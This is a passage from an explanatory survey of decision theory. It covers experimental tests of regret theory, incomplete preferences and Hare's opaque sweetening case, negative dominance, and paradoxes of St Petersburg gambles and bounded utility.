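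In a laboratory experiment with 289 students, reported in Loewenfeld's thesis, 48.1% of choices were for the gamble that regret aversion favours. The share was 45.1% among 145 people online and 39.0% in a later online experiment, where 158 people saw the same kind of table. Both online shares are clearly below 50%, so people online tended to choose the opposite of what regret theory predicts.

To measure how strong the tendency was, Loewenfeld and Zheng added a premium to every payment of one gamble, worth about 2%, 6% or 18% of its average. The dominated alternative received 15.2% of choices when the premium went to the gamble that was better in most states, and 27.1% when it went to the gamble with the single large advantage. So some people gave up money for the gamble that was more likely to give the higher payment.

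A statistical classification of the participants in the later online experiment put 49% in a group that almost always took the dominant gamble, however the outcomes were matched. About 17% consistently favoured the gamble that was better in most states, and another 21% favoured it weakly. The remaining 13% chose almost at random. The analysis found no group that behaved as regret theory predicts.

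The 17% behave roughly like the agents in Blavatskyy's *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, who choose whichever gamble is more likely to beat the other. Such an agent prefers *g* to *f*, *h* to *g* and *f* to *h*, which reverses the regret-averse agent's cycle. The regret formula describes her preferences if ψ is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. In October 2024, Loewenfeld and Zheng ran a further experiment, registered as *Correlation sensitivity*, to test whether people follow such a rule or are just less sensitive to large differences than regret theory assumes.

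Other evidence for regret theory has also weakened. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had found cyclical preferences among a 30% chance of 18, a 60% chance of 8 and a certain 4. According to Loewenfeld, later studies attributed these cycles to random errors. In 2015, Aurélien Baillon and colleagues measured each participant's sensitivity to regret, then designed three gambles for which regret theory predicted that participant would show a cycle. The cycles didn't appear, although simulations suggested that the experiment was almost certain to detect them. Their measurements had indicated regret aversion in most participants, but the method bases later questions on earlier answers, which gives people a reason to exaggerate.

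### Mistakes and reasoned preferences

Two variations in Loewenfeld and Zheng's later online experiment help distinguish confusion from a preference about how outcomes are matched. In both, people chose between options tied to the colours on a wheel.

| Version | What lined up in the columns | What the gambles paid in each state | Choices for the gamble that regret aversion would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
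| Ordinary table | Different payments | Different payments | 39.0% |
| Misaligned states | Different payments | The same payment | 46.1% |
| Misaligned payments | The same payments | Different payments | 43.3% |

In the version with misaligned states, the two options paid the same whatever colour came up, so they were the same gamble in Savage's sense, but the table listed the colours in a different order for each. Individuals had to choose one, so neither choice was a mistake, but the group's choices should have split evenly. The difference from 50% was small but statistically significant, which shows that some people compared payments that could never occur together. No feeling about what they might have had could justify this comparison.

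Choosing Box A is a more serious mistake, because it gives the person a worse chance of a good result. The same people would presumably reject it if they saw the version with five colours, since everyone who saw that version chose Box B. Splitting effects in general are hard to defend for a similar reason. Someone who prefers a gamble with two columns of 7 to the same gamble with one column of 7 isn't responding to any difference in what she could receive.

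In the version with misaligned payments, the columns made it easy to see that both options offered the same amounts with the same chances, but the two options still paid different amounts for each colour. People who favoured one option had to look up which payments went together. In this version, 22% of participants consistently chose the gamble that was better in most states, compared with 9% in the version with misaligned states. At least some of that 22% seem to have cared about how the payments were matched.

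Whether they had a good reason depends on how the comparison would affect them. If an agent will learn what the other gamble paid and feel regret, we should include the regret in the outcome. Choosing *f* over *g* can then give her "3 when she could have had 1", and choosing *g* over *f* "1 when she could have had 3". Described this way, the two choices no longer have the same distribution of outcomes, so a preference for *f* doesn't violate the rule about equivalent gambles. This defence is much weaker if she will never learn what the other gamble paid. Loewenfeld and Zheng varied whether participants learned the result immediately after a choice or only at the end, and then only for the choice that counted. This made almost no difference to which gamble they chose (47.8% against 48.4% in the laboratory), so anticipated regret probably didn't motivate most of them.

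Another experiment in Loewenfeld's thesis gives people a better reason to care about matching. One participant chose a gamble on behalf of another, who received the winnings and then decided whether to pay the chooser a bonus. The recipients knew exactly which gamble had been chosen, but they tended to pay the bonus if that gamble had turned out better than the alternative. Suppose such a recipient lets you choose between *f* and *g*. You will earn the bonus in two states out of three with *g*, but in only one with *f*. You would be right to choose *g*, even if the recipient would rather you chose *f*. Your preferences about money could still be perfectly transitive, because the two choices give you different chances of a bonus.

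## Gambles whose outcomes cannot be ranked against each other

Savage and Allais both assumed that a rational agent can rank any two options, but people often can't. The rule that equivalent gambles are equally good is harder to defend when their outcomes can't be ranked against each other. Even philosophers who would be indifferent between the heads bet and the tails bet disagree about whether the rule holds for such gambles.

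### Preferential gaps

An agent has a preferential gap between two outcomes if neither is at least as preferred as the other. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who can save her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche, but not both, and who has no preference about which. Then she remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not of avalanche victims. She would rather have the counselling than not, so saving her father becomes slightly more attractive, but she still has no preference about which parent to save.

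Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes a collector called Mira who can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, or even for five. If she were indifferent when offered four, any improvement, such as a fifth matchstick, would settle the choice, so she has a gap in her preferences. Large improvements can close a gap. For example, Mira would happily give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles.

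Bales and colleagues think that such gaps can be rational, partly because a finite mind can't compare infinitely many possible outcomes. But someone who has a gap between *A* and *B*, and accepts every swap she has nothing against, can lose money. She could exchange a slightly improved *B* for *A*, then *A* for the ordinary *B*, and then pay ten cents to get the improved *B* back. Bales and colleagues leave this problem aside. Francis and Gustafsson point out that if it makes gaps irrational, the objection to the rule disappears.

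### Hare's two boxes

The objection comes from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*. A coin toss decides which of two opaque boxes contains item *A* and which contains item *B*. You watch someone add a dollar to the right-hand box, and then you may take one box. *Hard Choices Made Harder* retells the case with holiday vouchers, one of them for skiing in the Alps. Suppose the other is for sailing, and you prefer neither holiday to the other, even if one comes with an extra dollar.

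| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Skiing | Sailing |
| Right box | Sailing and a dollar | Skiing and a dollar |

If the coin landed heads, you don't prefer sailing and a dollar to skiing. If it landed tails, you don't prefer skiing and a dollar to sailing. So whichever way it landed, you don't prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left box. But each box gives you an even chance of either holiday, and the right box also gives you a dollar.

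Without the dollar, the boxes would be equivalent gambles. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the right box would make it better than the left one. So if it can be rational not to prefer the right box even with the dollar, it can also be rational not to be indifferent between equivalent gambles.

Hare leans towards a theory called prospectism, which requires you to take the right box. It starts from all the ways of filling the gaps in your preferences that would make them complete and coherent. An option is permissible if at least one of these gives it the highest expected utility. However you fill the gap between skiing and sailing, you prefer each holiday with a dollar to the same holiday without one, so

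½ · *u*(skiing and a dollar) + ½ · *u*(sailing and a dollar) > ½ · *u*(skiing) + ½ · *u*(sailing).

The left box never has the highest expected utility, and prospectism therefore forbids taking it.

### The case for reasoning state by state

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an option if there is no state in which its outcome is worse than an alternative's. The left box meets this condition, so you may take it.

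One argument for having no preference between the boxes starts from what you would prefer if you looked inside them. Whatever you saw, you would have no preference. You already know this, and you know that you would still want the same things as you do now. So it seems that you may have no preference without looking.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a similar constraint for cases in which neither option is better but the two are not exactly equal. In a passage Lederman quotes, she says that theories that violate this constraint impose "requirements that transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value". We choose between gambles for the sake of their outcomes, and you can be certain that the right box won't give you an outcome you prefer to the one in the left box. She accuses anyone who still insists on the right box of having an "expected-value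 fetish".

Hare argues for the right box partly on the ground that the dollar is a reason to take it, while you know of no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues reply that reasons don't always add up item by item. Suppose you have lost all your clothes in a fire, and a charity offers you two boxes with vouchers for clothes shops. It adds a dollar to the right box and, if a coin lands heads, a suit to each box.

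| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Casual voucher and a suit | Formal voucher |
| Right box | Formal voucher, a suit and a dollar | Casual voucher and a dollar |

You like a suit together with casual clothes far more than any other combination here. Both boxes give you the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box gives you a dollar. But you should take the left box, because it is the only one that can give you both a suit and casual clothes.

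This is a good objection to adding up reasons, but not to stochastic dominance. Here the boxes give you different chances of the complete outcomes, since the left box gives you an even chance of the best combination and the right box gives you none. In Hare's case, each box gives you the same chance of each holiday, and you would want the dollar just as much with either holiday.

Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism depends on exactly equal chances. Suppose a die puts the sailing voucher in the right box five times out of six. The right box then gives you a 5/6 chance of sailing and the left box a 5/6 chance of skiing, and prospectism lets you take either box, even though only one comes with a dollar. They find this surprising, because if there were only one box, you would take the dollar with it whatever the chances. But with two boxes and unequal chances, you are mostly choosing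 between holidays that you don't rank against each other. The rule about equivalent gambles doesn't apply, because the boxes wouldn't be equivalent even without the dollar.

### When not to defer to your informed self

Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt the attitudes of our informed selves. Suppose two tickets are both good for a ski holiday. One adds a dollar if a coin lands heads, and the other adds it if the coin lands tails. Your informed self will certainly not be indifferent between the tickets, but you should be indifferent now.

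A defender could say that we should defer to our informed selves only about what they prefer, and not about their lack of indifference. This doesn't help, because you also know that your informed self will prefer one ticket or the other, and you shouldn't prefer either now. The defender could instead limit deference to attitudes that settle what to choose. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a choice between betting on heads, betting on tails and not betting, where each bet wins 10 euros if correct and loses 30 if not. Your informed self will certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but you would be foolish to bet, since each bet loses 10 euros on average.

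Unlike the example with the losing bets, the example with the tickets assumes that we should be indifferent between mirror-image bets. The woman who counts payments on heads double would deny this. Given both examples, the defender needs a reason to defer to an informed self's lack of preference in particular. Without one, the appeal to an informed self adds little to the principle it was supposed to support.

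### What it means to care only about outcomes

Schoenfield's argument is harder to dismiss, because if outcomes don't matter in choosing between gambles, it is unclear what else should. Francis and Gustafsson accept that outcomes are what matter, but ask what follows from this. It can't follow that you should always maximise your chance of getting the outcome you prefer, since it is sometimes reasonable to take a 40% chance of a large gain.

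A more promising interpretation is to weight how much better one gamble does in each state by that state's probability, and to count a state as neutral if you prefer neither outcome there. But then a gamble that is better in one state and never worse must be better overall, which leads to a cycle, as with the following three gambles on three equally probable states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
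|---|---|---|---|
| *G*₁ | Skiing and a dollar | Sailing | Skiing |
| *G*₂ | Skiing | Skiing and a dollar | Sailing |
| *G*₃ | Sailing | Skiing | Skiing and a dollar |

*G*₁ has a better outcome than *G*₂ in State 1, and you have a preferential gap between their outcomes in each of the other two states. So you should prefer *G*₁ to *G*₂. By the same reasoning, you should prefer *G*₂ to *G*₃ because of State 2, and *G*₃ to *G*₁ because of State 3.

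All three gambles have the same distribution, as in the regret-averse agent's cycle, but here the agent gives no extra weight to large differences. The cycle comes from treating outcomes that cannot be ranked as though they were equally good. Bales and colleagues are attracted to a strong version of their principle that produces this cycle when the gambles are compared in pairs, but they defend only a weaker version. The weaker version avoids the cycle because it never requires you to prefer one gamble to another.

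Francis and Gustafsson suggest that caring about outcomes means caring about the features that make them attractive. Suppose a lawyer's career pays better, a poet's is more fulfilling, and you neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. One gamble gives you law on heads and poetry on tails. The other gives you poetry on heads and law on tails, plus a dollar either way. Each gamble is more fulfilling than the other on one side of the coin, by the same amount. The salary differences also cancel, except for the extra dollar. So the second gamble is better in terms of the features you care about, even though, however the coin lands, you won't prefer its outcome to the first gamble's.

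This explains well why the dollar matters. It assumes that more fulfilment on heads exactly offsets the same amount on tails, which repeats the comparison between the heads bet and the tails bet with fulfilment in place of money. But most people who reason state by state would accept that assumption for a single good.

### Exchanging equally probable states

In *Stochastic Dominance and Opaque Sweetening* (2018), Ralf Bader answers that we may swap equally probable states if an outcome's value doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. Sailing is just as good after heads as after tails, so we can rearrange the right box to contain skiing and a dollar on heads, and sailing and a dollar on tails. The right box is then better than the left box in both states. According to Lederman, Bader also rejects the charge of a fetish, because his argument uses only stochastic dominance and no expected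 values.

Someone who reasons state by state can agree that the coin doesn't affect how good a holiday is. She would object that the exchange changes which holiday she would have had with the other box. In the state where the left box offers skiing, the right box offers sailing plus a dollar before the exchange and skiing plus a dollar afterwards. Much like a regret theorist, she thinks it matters what she would have got instead in each state, although she need not expect any regret.

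The usual definition of stochastic dominance also needs repair when some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose you cannot rank a skiing holiday against a sailing holiday. One gamble gives you an even chance of both holidays or nothing, and a second gives you an even chance of skiing or sailing. Each gives you a 1/2 chance of something at least as good as skiing, a 1/2 chance of something at least as good as sailing, and a certainty of something at least as good as nothing. Only the first can give you both holidays, so it dominates by the usual definition, and you would have to risk getting nothing when you could be sure of a holiday.

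Lederman credits Russell with noticing this kind of problem and gives a better definition. On this definition, one gamble dominates another if we can pair each chance in the first with an equal chance in the second so that the first gamble's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. We can't pair the chance of nothing with a holiday in this way, so the definition avoids the bad result. In Hare's case, we can still pair each holiday with the same holiday plus a dollar.

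### Francis and Gustafsson's argument

Bader's answer relies on exchanging the states, so it would be useful to derive the exchange from something that his opponents already accept. Francis and Gustafsson try to do this with three premises:

1. "At least as preferred as" is transitive.
2. If two gambles share their outcomes in some states, the agent ranks them as she would rank them given that none of those states occurs. This is their version of the sure-thing principle.
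3. If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect she cares about, she is indifferent between an even gamble on the two and the same gamble with the states exchanged.

The third premise does not apply directly to skiing and sailing, because each is better than the other in some respects. Suppose a third voucher is for a night in a motorway hotel, which is worse than either holiday in every respect. Suppose also that there are three equally probable states.

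| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G*₁ | Skiing | Sailing | Hotel |
| *G*₂ | Hotel | Sailing | Skiing |
| *G*₃ | Sailing | Hotel | Skiing |
| *G*₄ | Sailing | Skiing | Hotel |

*G*₁ and *G*₂ both give sailing in State 2, but they swap skiing and the hotel between the other two states. The third premise implies that the agent is indifferent to this swap given that State 2 doesn't occur, and the second premise then implies that she is indifferent between the whole gambles. For the same reasons, she is indifferent between *G*₂ and *G*₃, which swap sailing and the hotel, and between *G*₃ and *G*₄, which swap skiing and the hotel.

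By transitivity, she is indifferent between *G*₁ and *G*₄. Both yield the hotel in State 3, so she is also indifferent between them given that State 3 doesn't occur. In that case both are even gambles, one yielding skiing in State 1 and sailing in State 2, and the other yielding the reverse. So she is indifferent to which state yields which holiday, even though she can't rank the holidays.

In Hare's case, this makes her indifferent between the left box and a box with the holidays swapped. Adding a dollar to the swapped box improves it in every state and makes it identical to the right box, so by transitivity she must prefer the right box to the left one.

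The argument needs a third state, so it wouldn't work if heads and tails were the only possibilities. We can add one by supposing, for instance, that there was a one-in-three chance of the organisers calling off the toss.

Francis and Gustafsson argue that the advantages of skiing and sailing over the hotel need not lie on a single scale. If they don't, we can't compare skiing with sailing by asking how much better each is than the hotel. Similarly, knowing how much better an apple is than poison, and how much better an orange is, doesn't tell us how to compare apples with oranges.

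### Which premise to give up

Someone who wants to permit the left box has to reject at least one of the three premises. Rejecting the second because of Allais' paradox won't help much. Francis and Gustafsson think there are independent objections to Allais' preferences, but their argument doesn't depend on those objections. Every step compares two gambles that differ only by an exchange of outcomes, so the argument uses only the part of the sure-thing principle that covers exchanges. As with Machina and Schmeidler's condition, an agent can accept that part and still value security as Allais did.

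If she keeps the first two premises, she has to reject the third. Since she isn't indifferent to exchanging skiing with sailing, she can't be indifferent both to exchanging skiing with the hotel and to exchanging sailing with the hotel. So she must violate the rule about equivalent gambles even in a case where she can rank the outcomes.

Lederman found a related problem, using the example of Mira, who neither likes nor dislikes risk. At least in small numbers, she values each additional marble as much as the last marble, and each additional matchstick as much as the last matchstick. She can choose between two bets on a fair coin.

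| Bet | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchsticks only | Loses 4 matchsticks | Wins 4 matchsticks | No change |
| Marbles only | Loses 2 marbles | Wins 4 marbles | Gains 1 marble |

Mira should value the matchstick bet as much as what she has now, and the marble bet as much as one extra marble. So she should prefer the marble bet. But she doesn't prefer its result in either state. It leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles on heads than the matchstick bet would, and with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks on tails, and she can't decide about either trade. Anyone who reasons state by state must therefore let her take the matchstick bet.

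Hare's other theory, deferentialism, which permits taking the left box, has even stranger results. It lets Mira fill the gaps in her preferences differently in different states, so she could value a matchstick at 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails. She may then turn down a bet that wins 100 matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails, because she would gain 0.1 on heads and lose 0.999 on tails. The theory permits this even though only matchsticks are at stake and she always wants more of them.

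These results make a strong case for the right box. But the woman who counts payments on heads double can reject the third premise. Francis and Gustafsson consider the complaint that this premise assumes most of what they set out to prove. They reply that Hare's case was supposed to cast doubt on stochastic dominance when outcomes can't be ranked, and that their premise covers only outcomes that can be ranked. This is a good answer to Hare. But their argument extends the rule about equivalent gambles from outcomes that can be ranked to outcomes that can't, without justifying the rule to someone who rejects it for both.

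In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Ryan Doody also thinks that critics dismissed prospectism too quickly for violating a dominance principle, but he argues that prospectism has a worse problem. Lederman cites Doody's work for the principle "Never Better, Likely Worse", which permits you to refuse a gamble that is better in no state and more likely than not to be worse. This principle leads to a puzzle that remains even if we ignore which outcome falls in which state.

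### Negative dominance

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two trades Mira makes. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. Lederman calls this gamble the Hard Game. On average, she gains one matchstick and one marble, which suggests that she should want to play. But she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has.

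Negative dominance is the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. It therefore forbids Mira to prefer the Hard Game. The principle has some appeal. If we offered her both trades and the option of keeping what she has, she would be unable to choose. It would be odd if she had a clear preference once the trade was going to be decided by a coin toss.

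But the independence axiom requires her to prefer the game. In the table below, each pair gives the change in matchsticks, then in marbles, and the outcomes in each row are equally probable.

| Gamble | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Present holdings | (0, 0) |
| Die roll | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) |
| Improved die roll | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) |
| Hard Game | (4, −2), (−2, 4) |

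1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even bet to win or lose four matchsticks, and likewise for marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and an even chance of facing either bet, which amounts to the die roll.
2. The improved die roll adds four marbles to one outcome and four matchsticks to another, so she prefers it to the die roll.
3. Two outcomes of the improved roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), both bring four marbles. An even chance of these is worth as much to her as their average, (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth as much as (4, −2). By independence, she is indifferent between the improved die roll and the Hard Game.

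By transitivity, she prefers the Hard Game to what she has, which violates negative dominance.

This case differs from Hare's boxes because exchanging heads and tails in the Hard Game doesn't make it better than her present holdings in any state. Negative dominance doesn't show that you may take the left box, because you prefer skiing and a dollar, which might be in the right box, to skiing, which might be in the left one. The principle depends only on which outcomes a gamble might yield, so an agent can satisfy it and still be indifferent between all equivalent gambles. Someone who takes the right box therefore still has to choose between negative dominance and independence.

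Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance. Suppose one job offers 160,000 dollars and 35 days of holiday. Another offers, with equal chances, either 100,000 dollars and 55 days or 200,000 dollars and 5 days. The second job offers less of both on average, 150,000 dollars and 30 days, so someone who values both goods evenly should prefer the first. But she may be unable to rank the first job against either of the second job's possible packages. Francis and Gustafsson think that negative dominance, like state-by-state reasoning, gives too much weight to how outcomes rank overall and too little to what makes them good.

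Following the averages also has drawbacks. Suppose Mira can have one extra marble and one extra matchstick for certain, or take a gamble. The gamble gives her a 60% chance of keeping what she has now, a 20% chance of gaining nine matchsticks and losing three marbles, and a 20% chance of gaining nine marbles and losing three matchsticks. It averages a gain of 1.2 of each, so independence favours it. But if she cannot rank either trade against the certain gain, the gamble never gives her anything she prefers to that gain, and 60% of the time it gives her something worse. Lederman uses a more general form of this example against "Never Better, Likely Worse".

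If we want to keep negative dominance, we have to give up independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that we can do this and still keep stochastic dominance. We can even value a gamble at its average whenever the agent can rank all its outcomes. On this theory, we can reject the third step above, in which the improved die roll becomes the Hard Game. But Lederman doesn't know why independence should fail there. Allais' reasons help little, because they permit caution without requiring it, and Mira isn't cautious.

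On the other side, Lederman asks why Mira should prefer a game when she prefers none of its prizes to what she has. One explanation is that one of the trades is better for her than what she has, but it is indeterminate which. The Hard Game could then be determinately better even though neither trade is determinately better. This explanation wouldn't satisfy people who think that some outcomes really are neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good. Lederman remains undecided.

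### Two people and one coin

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use negative dominance to argue that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's is better for a person, that the two are not equally good, and that slightly improving the artist's life doesn't change this. Suppose also that a fair coin decides how two people will live.

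| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
| Lottery 2, first person | Slightly better artist | Banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | Artist | Banker |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces either two artists or two bankers. If we can't rank the two lives, it seems that we can't rank one of each against two of the same either, and a slight improvement shouldn't change that. So no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, and by negative dominance Lottery 2 isn't better than Lottery 1.

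But it gives the first person a better artist's life with the same probability, and the second person the same chances as before. Tarsney and colleagues' principle of Personal Good implies that it is better overall. Everyone's chance of existing is the same under both lotteries, and in such cases the principle favours a lottery that stochastically dominates the other for someone and is at least as good by the same standard for everyone else.

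Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to populations of different sizes by replacing the banker's life with never existing. The extended argument counts against the view that adding a person with a certain kind of life can produce an outcome that is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as the original.

People who believe in gaps can escape the conclusion by denying that a gap between two lives creates a gap between outcomes that differ only in one person's life. Tarsney and colleagues see little basis for this, since it would mean that swapping one life for the other makes the world better, worse or exactly as good. Some egalitarians would also escape it by rejecting Personal Good, because under that principle only each person's chances matter, and how equal people turn out to be has no separate importance.

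Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response is to reject negative dominance, especially for those who think it is merely indeterminate which life is better. People who reason state by state can't do this, because their principle implies negative dominance. They would have to reject Personal Good instead, and they have a reason to, because it already includes the rule about equivalent gambles for lives that nobody can rank. Lottery 2 gives the second person an artist's life on heads and a banker's on tails, Lottery 1 gives her the reverse, and Personal Good treats the two as equally good for her.

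## Gambles with unlimited payoffs

If there is no limit to how good outcomes can be, the rule about equivalent gambles can cause trouble even for an agent who can rank every outcome and measure its value exactly. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, *Z*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and *Z* pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The payoffs are in units of utility, so the diminishing value of money doesn't matter. The agent values any gamble with finitely many possible payoffs at its expected payoff.

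Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, find out what *Z* is worth by cutting it short. Suppose a gamble pays the same as *Z* if heads comes up within *n* tosses, and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff is

1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + … + 1/2ⁿ · 2ⁿ = *n*.

*Z* never pays less than this shortened gamble and sometimes pays more, so by statewise dominance *Z* is worth more than *n*. Since this holds for every *n*, the agent prefers *Z* to any finite payoff. But *Z* always pays a finite amount, so she prefers it to every payoff it could give her. An infinite payoff, one better than every finite payoff, is not exactly as good as *Z* either, because she would be certain to lose by trading it for *Z*. So no sure outcome is exactly as good as *Z*.

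### Three gambles with one distribution

In 2009 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that the rule about equivalent gambles can conflict with other plausible principles when it is applied to such gambles. Suppose we toss one more fair coin and use it to define two further gambles, *X* and *Y*.

| Gamble | Extra toss lands heads | Extra toss lands tails |
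|---|---|---|
| *X* | 2 | 2*Z* |
| *Y* | 2*Z* | 2 |
| *X* − *Z* | 2 − *Z* | *Z* |
| *Z* − *Y* | −*Z* | *Z* − 2 |

*X* pays 2 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it pays twice what *Z* pays, so it pays 4 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the same distribution as *Z*. *Y* also has this distribution, because it only exchanges heads and tails. But *X* and *Y* together always pay 2 more than two copies of *Z*. If *Z* pays 8, for example, one of them pays 2 and the other pays 16, for a total of 18, while two copies of *Z* pay 16.

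This couldn't happen if *Z* had a finite average *m*, because *X* would then average 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 2*m* = *m* + 1, and the two gambles would have different distributions.

The contradiction requires three premises, which Meacham sets out in a simplified version of the proof. The gamble *f* − *g* pays, in each state, what *f* pays minus what *g* pays.

- Indifference is transitive.
- If the agent is indifferent between *f* and *g*, she is indifferent between *f* − *g* and nothing.
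- If a gamble pays at least some fixed positive amount in every state, she prefers it to nothing.

The premise about differences seems plausible, because *f* − *g* is what she gains by exchanging *g* for *f*. Now suppose she is indifferent between all equivalent gambles. She is then indifferent between *X* and *Z*, and between *Z* and *Y*. By the premise, she is indifferent between *X* − *Z* and nothing, and between *Z* − *Y* and nothing. By transitivity, she is indifferent between *X* − *Z* and *Z* − *Y*, so by the premise again she is indifferent between their difference, *X* + *Y* − 2*Z*, and nothing. But *X* + *Y* − 2*Z* pays 2 in every state, so she must prefer it to nothing.

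### Infinitely many events

The sure-thing principle leads to another conflict if we apply it to infinitely many events at once. Russell and Isaacs call this version the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose infinitely many events, each with positive probability, divide up the states. If the agent finds *g* at least as good as *f* given each event, she must find *g* at least as good overall. If she also prefers *g* given at least one event, she must prefer *g* overall.

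Suppose two tickets for the St Petersburg gamble, *A* and *B*, depend on different coins. If *A* pays 16, then *B* is better, because an unresolved St Petersburg gamble is better than any finite payoff. The same is true for any other amount *A* might pay, so the principle requires the agent to prefer *B* to *A*. But we can also divide the states according to what *B* pays, and then the principle requires her to prefer *A* to *B*.

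The tickets are equivalent, so both preferences violate the rule about equivalent gambles. But the principle contradicts itself here even without that rule. The principle also conflicts directly with the rule when applied to *X* and *Z*. Whatever *Z* pays, *X* is an even gamble between 2 and twice that amount, which averages 1 more than *Z* pays. The principle therefore requires her to prefer *X* to *Z*, even though they have the same distribution.

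Russell and Isaacs show how someone can lose money this way. Lin values every dollar equally and holds ticket *A*. A stranger across town offers her ticket *B* and 100 dollars in exchange for *A*. The trip costs 50 dollars, and she goes because she prefers *B* plus 50 dollars to *A*. When she arrives, she learns that *B* has paid 16 dollars. She would now rather keep *A*, so she goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever *B* had paid, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed home.

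If Lin foresees her own choices, a different offer makes her lose money unnecessarily. This time the stranger will visit her, tell her what *A* pays, and then offer her *B* in exchange for *A* plus 100 dollars. She knows that she will accept, whatever *A* turns out to pay. For now, she would rather keep *A* and lose 50 dollars than make that trade, so she pays 50 dollars to avoid the meeting. But she could have met the stranger, refused the trade, and kept *A* without paying anything.

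### Which ways out solve which problem

There are four main ways out, and only one of them removes both conflicts.

| Way out | Conflict over differences | Conflict over infinitely many events |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities have limits | Removed | Removed |
| The sure-thing principle covers only finite partitions | Remains | Removed |
| Equivalent gambles can differ in value | Removed | Remains |
| The premises about differences are false | Removed | Remains |

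So an agent with unlimited utilities has to restrict the sure-thing principle to finite partitions in any case, because the infinite version leads to a contradiction when applied to the two tickets. She still has to choose between valuing equivalent gambles equally and accepting the premises about differences.

### Limits on utility

If utilities are bounded, no outcome is better than some fixed level, so the payoffs of *Z* cannot keep doubling. Suppose the limit is 1,024. The closest gamble to *Z* then pays 1,024 whenever the first nine tosses all land tails, and it is worth only 11. The corresponding *X* doesn't exist, because it would sometimes have to pay 2,048.

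Savage's own postulates imply such limits. P7 requires the agent to find one gamble at least as good as another if she finds it at least as good as every outcome of the other. Suppose utilities were unlimited. Savage's theory allows any assignment of outcomes to states, and P6 guarantees that there are events with the probabilities we need, so she would have to rank *Z*. Let *W* be a gamble that yields *Z* if an extra toss lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. If we cut *W* short after *n* of the tosses that determine *Z*'s payoff, it averages *n*/2, so the full *W* is better than any finite payoff. Since every payoff of *Z* is finite, P7 requires her to find *W* at least as good as *Z*. But both gambles yield *Z* if the extra toss lands tails, and if it lands heads *Z* pays at least 2 while *W* pays nothing, so by the sure-thing principle she must prefer *Z*. This contradiction shows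 that utilities have an upper limit, and a similar argument with losses gives a lower limit.

P7 extends a limited form of the sure-thing principle to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and this is enough to make utilities bounded. Without P7, Savage's theorem covers gambles with finitely many outcomes and allows utilities of any size.

Russell and Isaacs defend a slightly weaker limit. They find most arguments for bounded utility unimpressive, including the argument that nobody would pay a fortune for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because people judge large numbers badly. Participants in one experiment offered no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. A better argument, they think, is that the reasons for accepting the sure-thing principle with finitely many events also apply to infinitely many. If Lin's losses don't show that anything is wrong with her preferences, similar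 losses can't show that anything is wrong with people who violate P2.

Their condition forbids an infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. If real numbers can represent the utilities, the utilities must therefore be bounded. But the condition allows someone to prefer any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to the park. For that person, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. No real-valued utility function can represent this preference, but the condition allows it because the values don't keep doubling forever.

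Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who pointed out that if utility is bounded, there must be some time so far away that you should give up a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. This assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same amount of utility whatever your future is like. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give an example without that assumption. However small the chance, there is some number of extra years of life such that Methuselah would rather have that chance of getting them than a certain dollar. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility.

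Russell and Isaacs agree that Methuselah's preferences seem fine, and they are even more troubled by similar cases about saving large numbers of people. They say they are not sure what to think. This is a serious concession because their argument was meant to show that such preferences are irrational.

### Restricting the sure-thing principle

P2 supports the sure-thing principle only for finite partitions, and restricting the principle to finite partitions is enough to avoid the contradiction with the two tickets. If we divide the possible payoffs of *A* into finitely many events, at least one event leaves *A*'s payoff unlimited. Given that *A* pays more than 1,024, for instance, it is a St Petersburg gamble with payoffs 1,024 times as large as usual. The agent has no reason to prefer *B* in that case, so it isn't true that she prefers *B* in every case.

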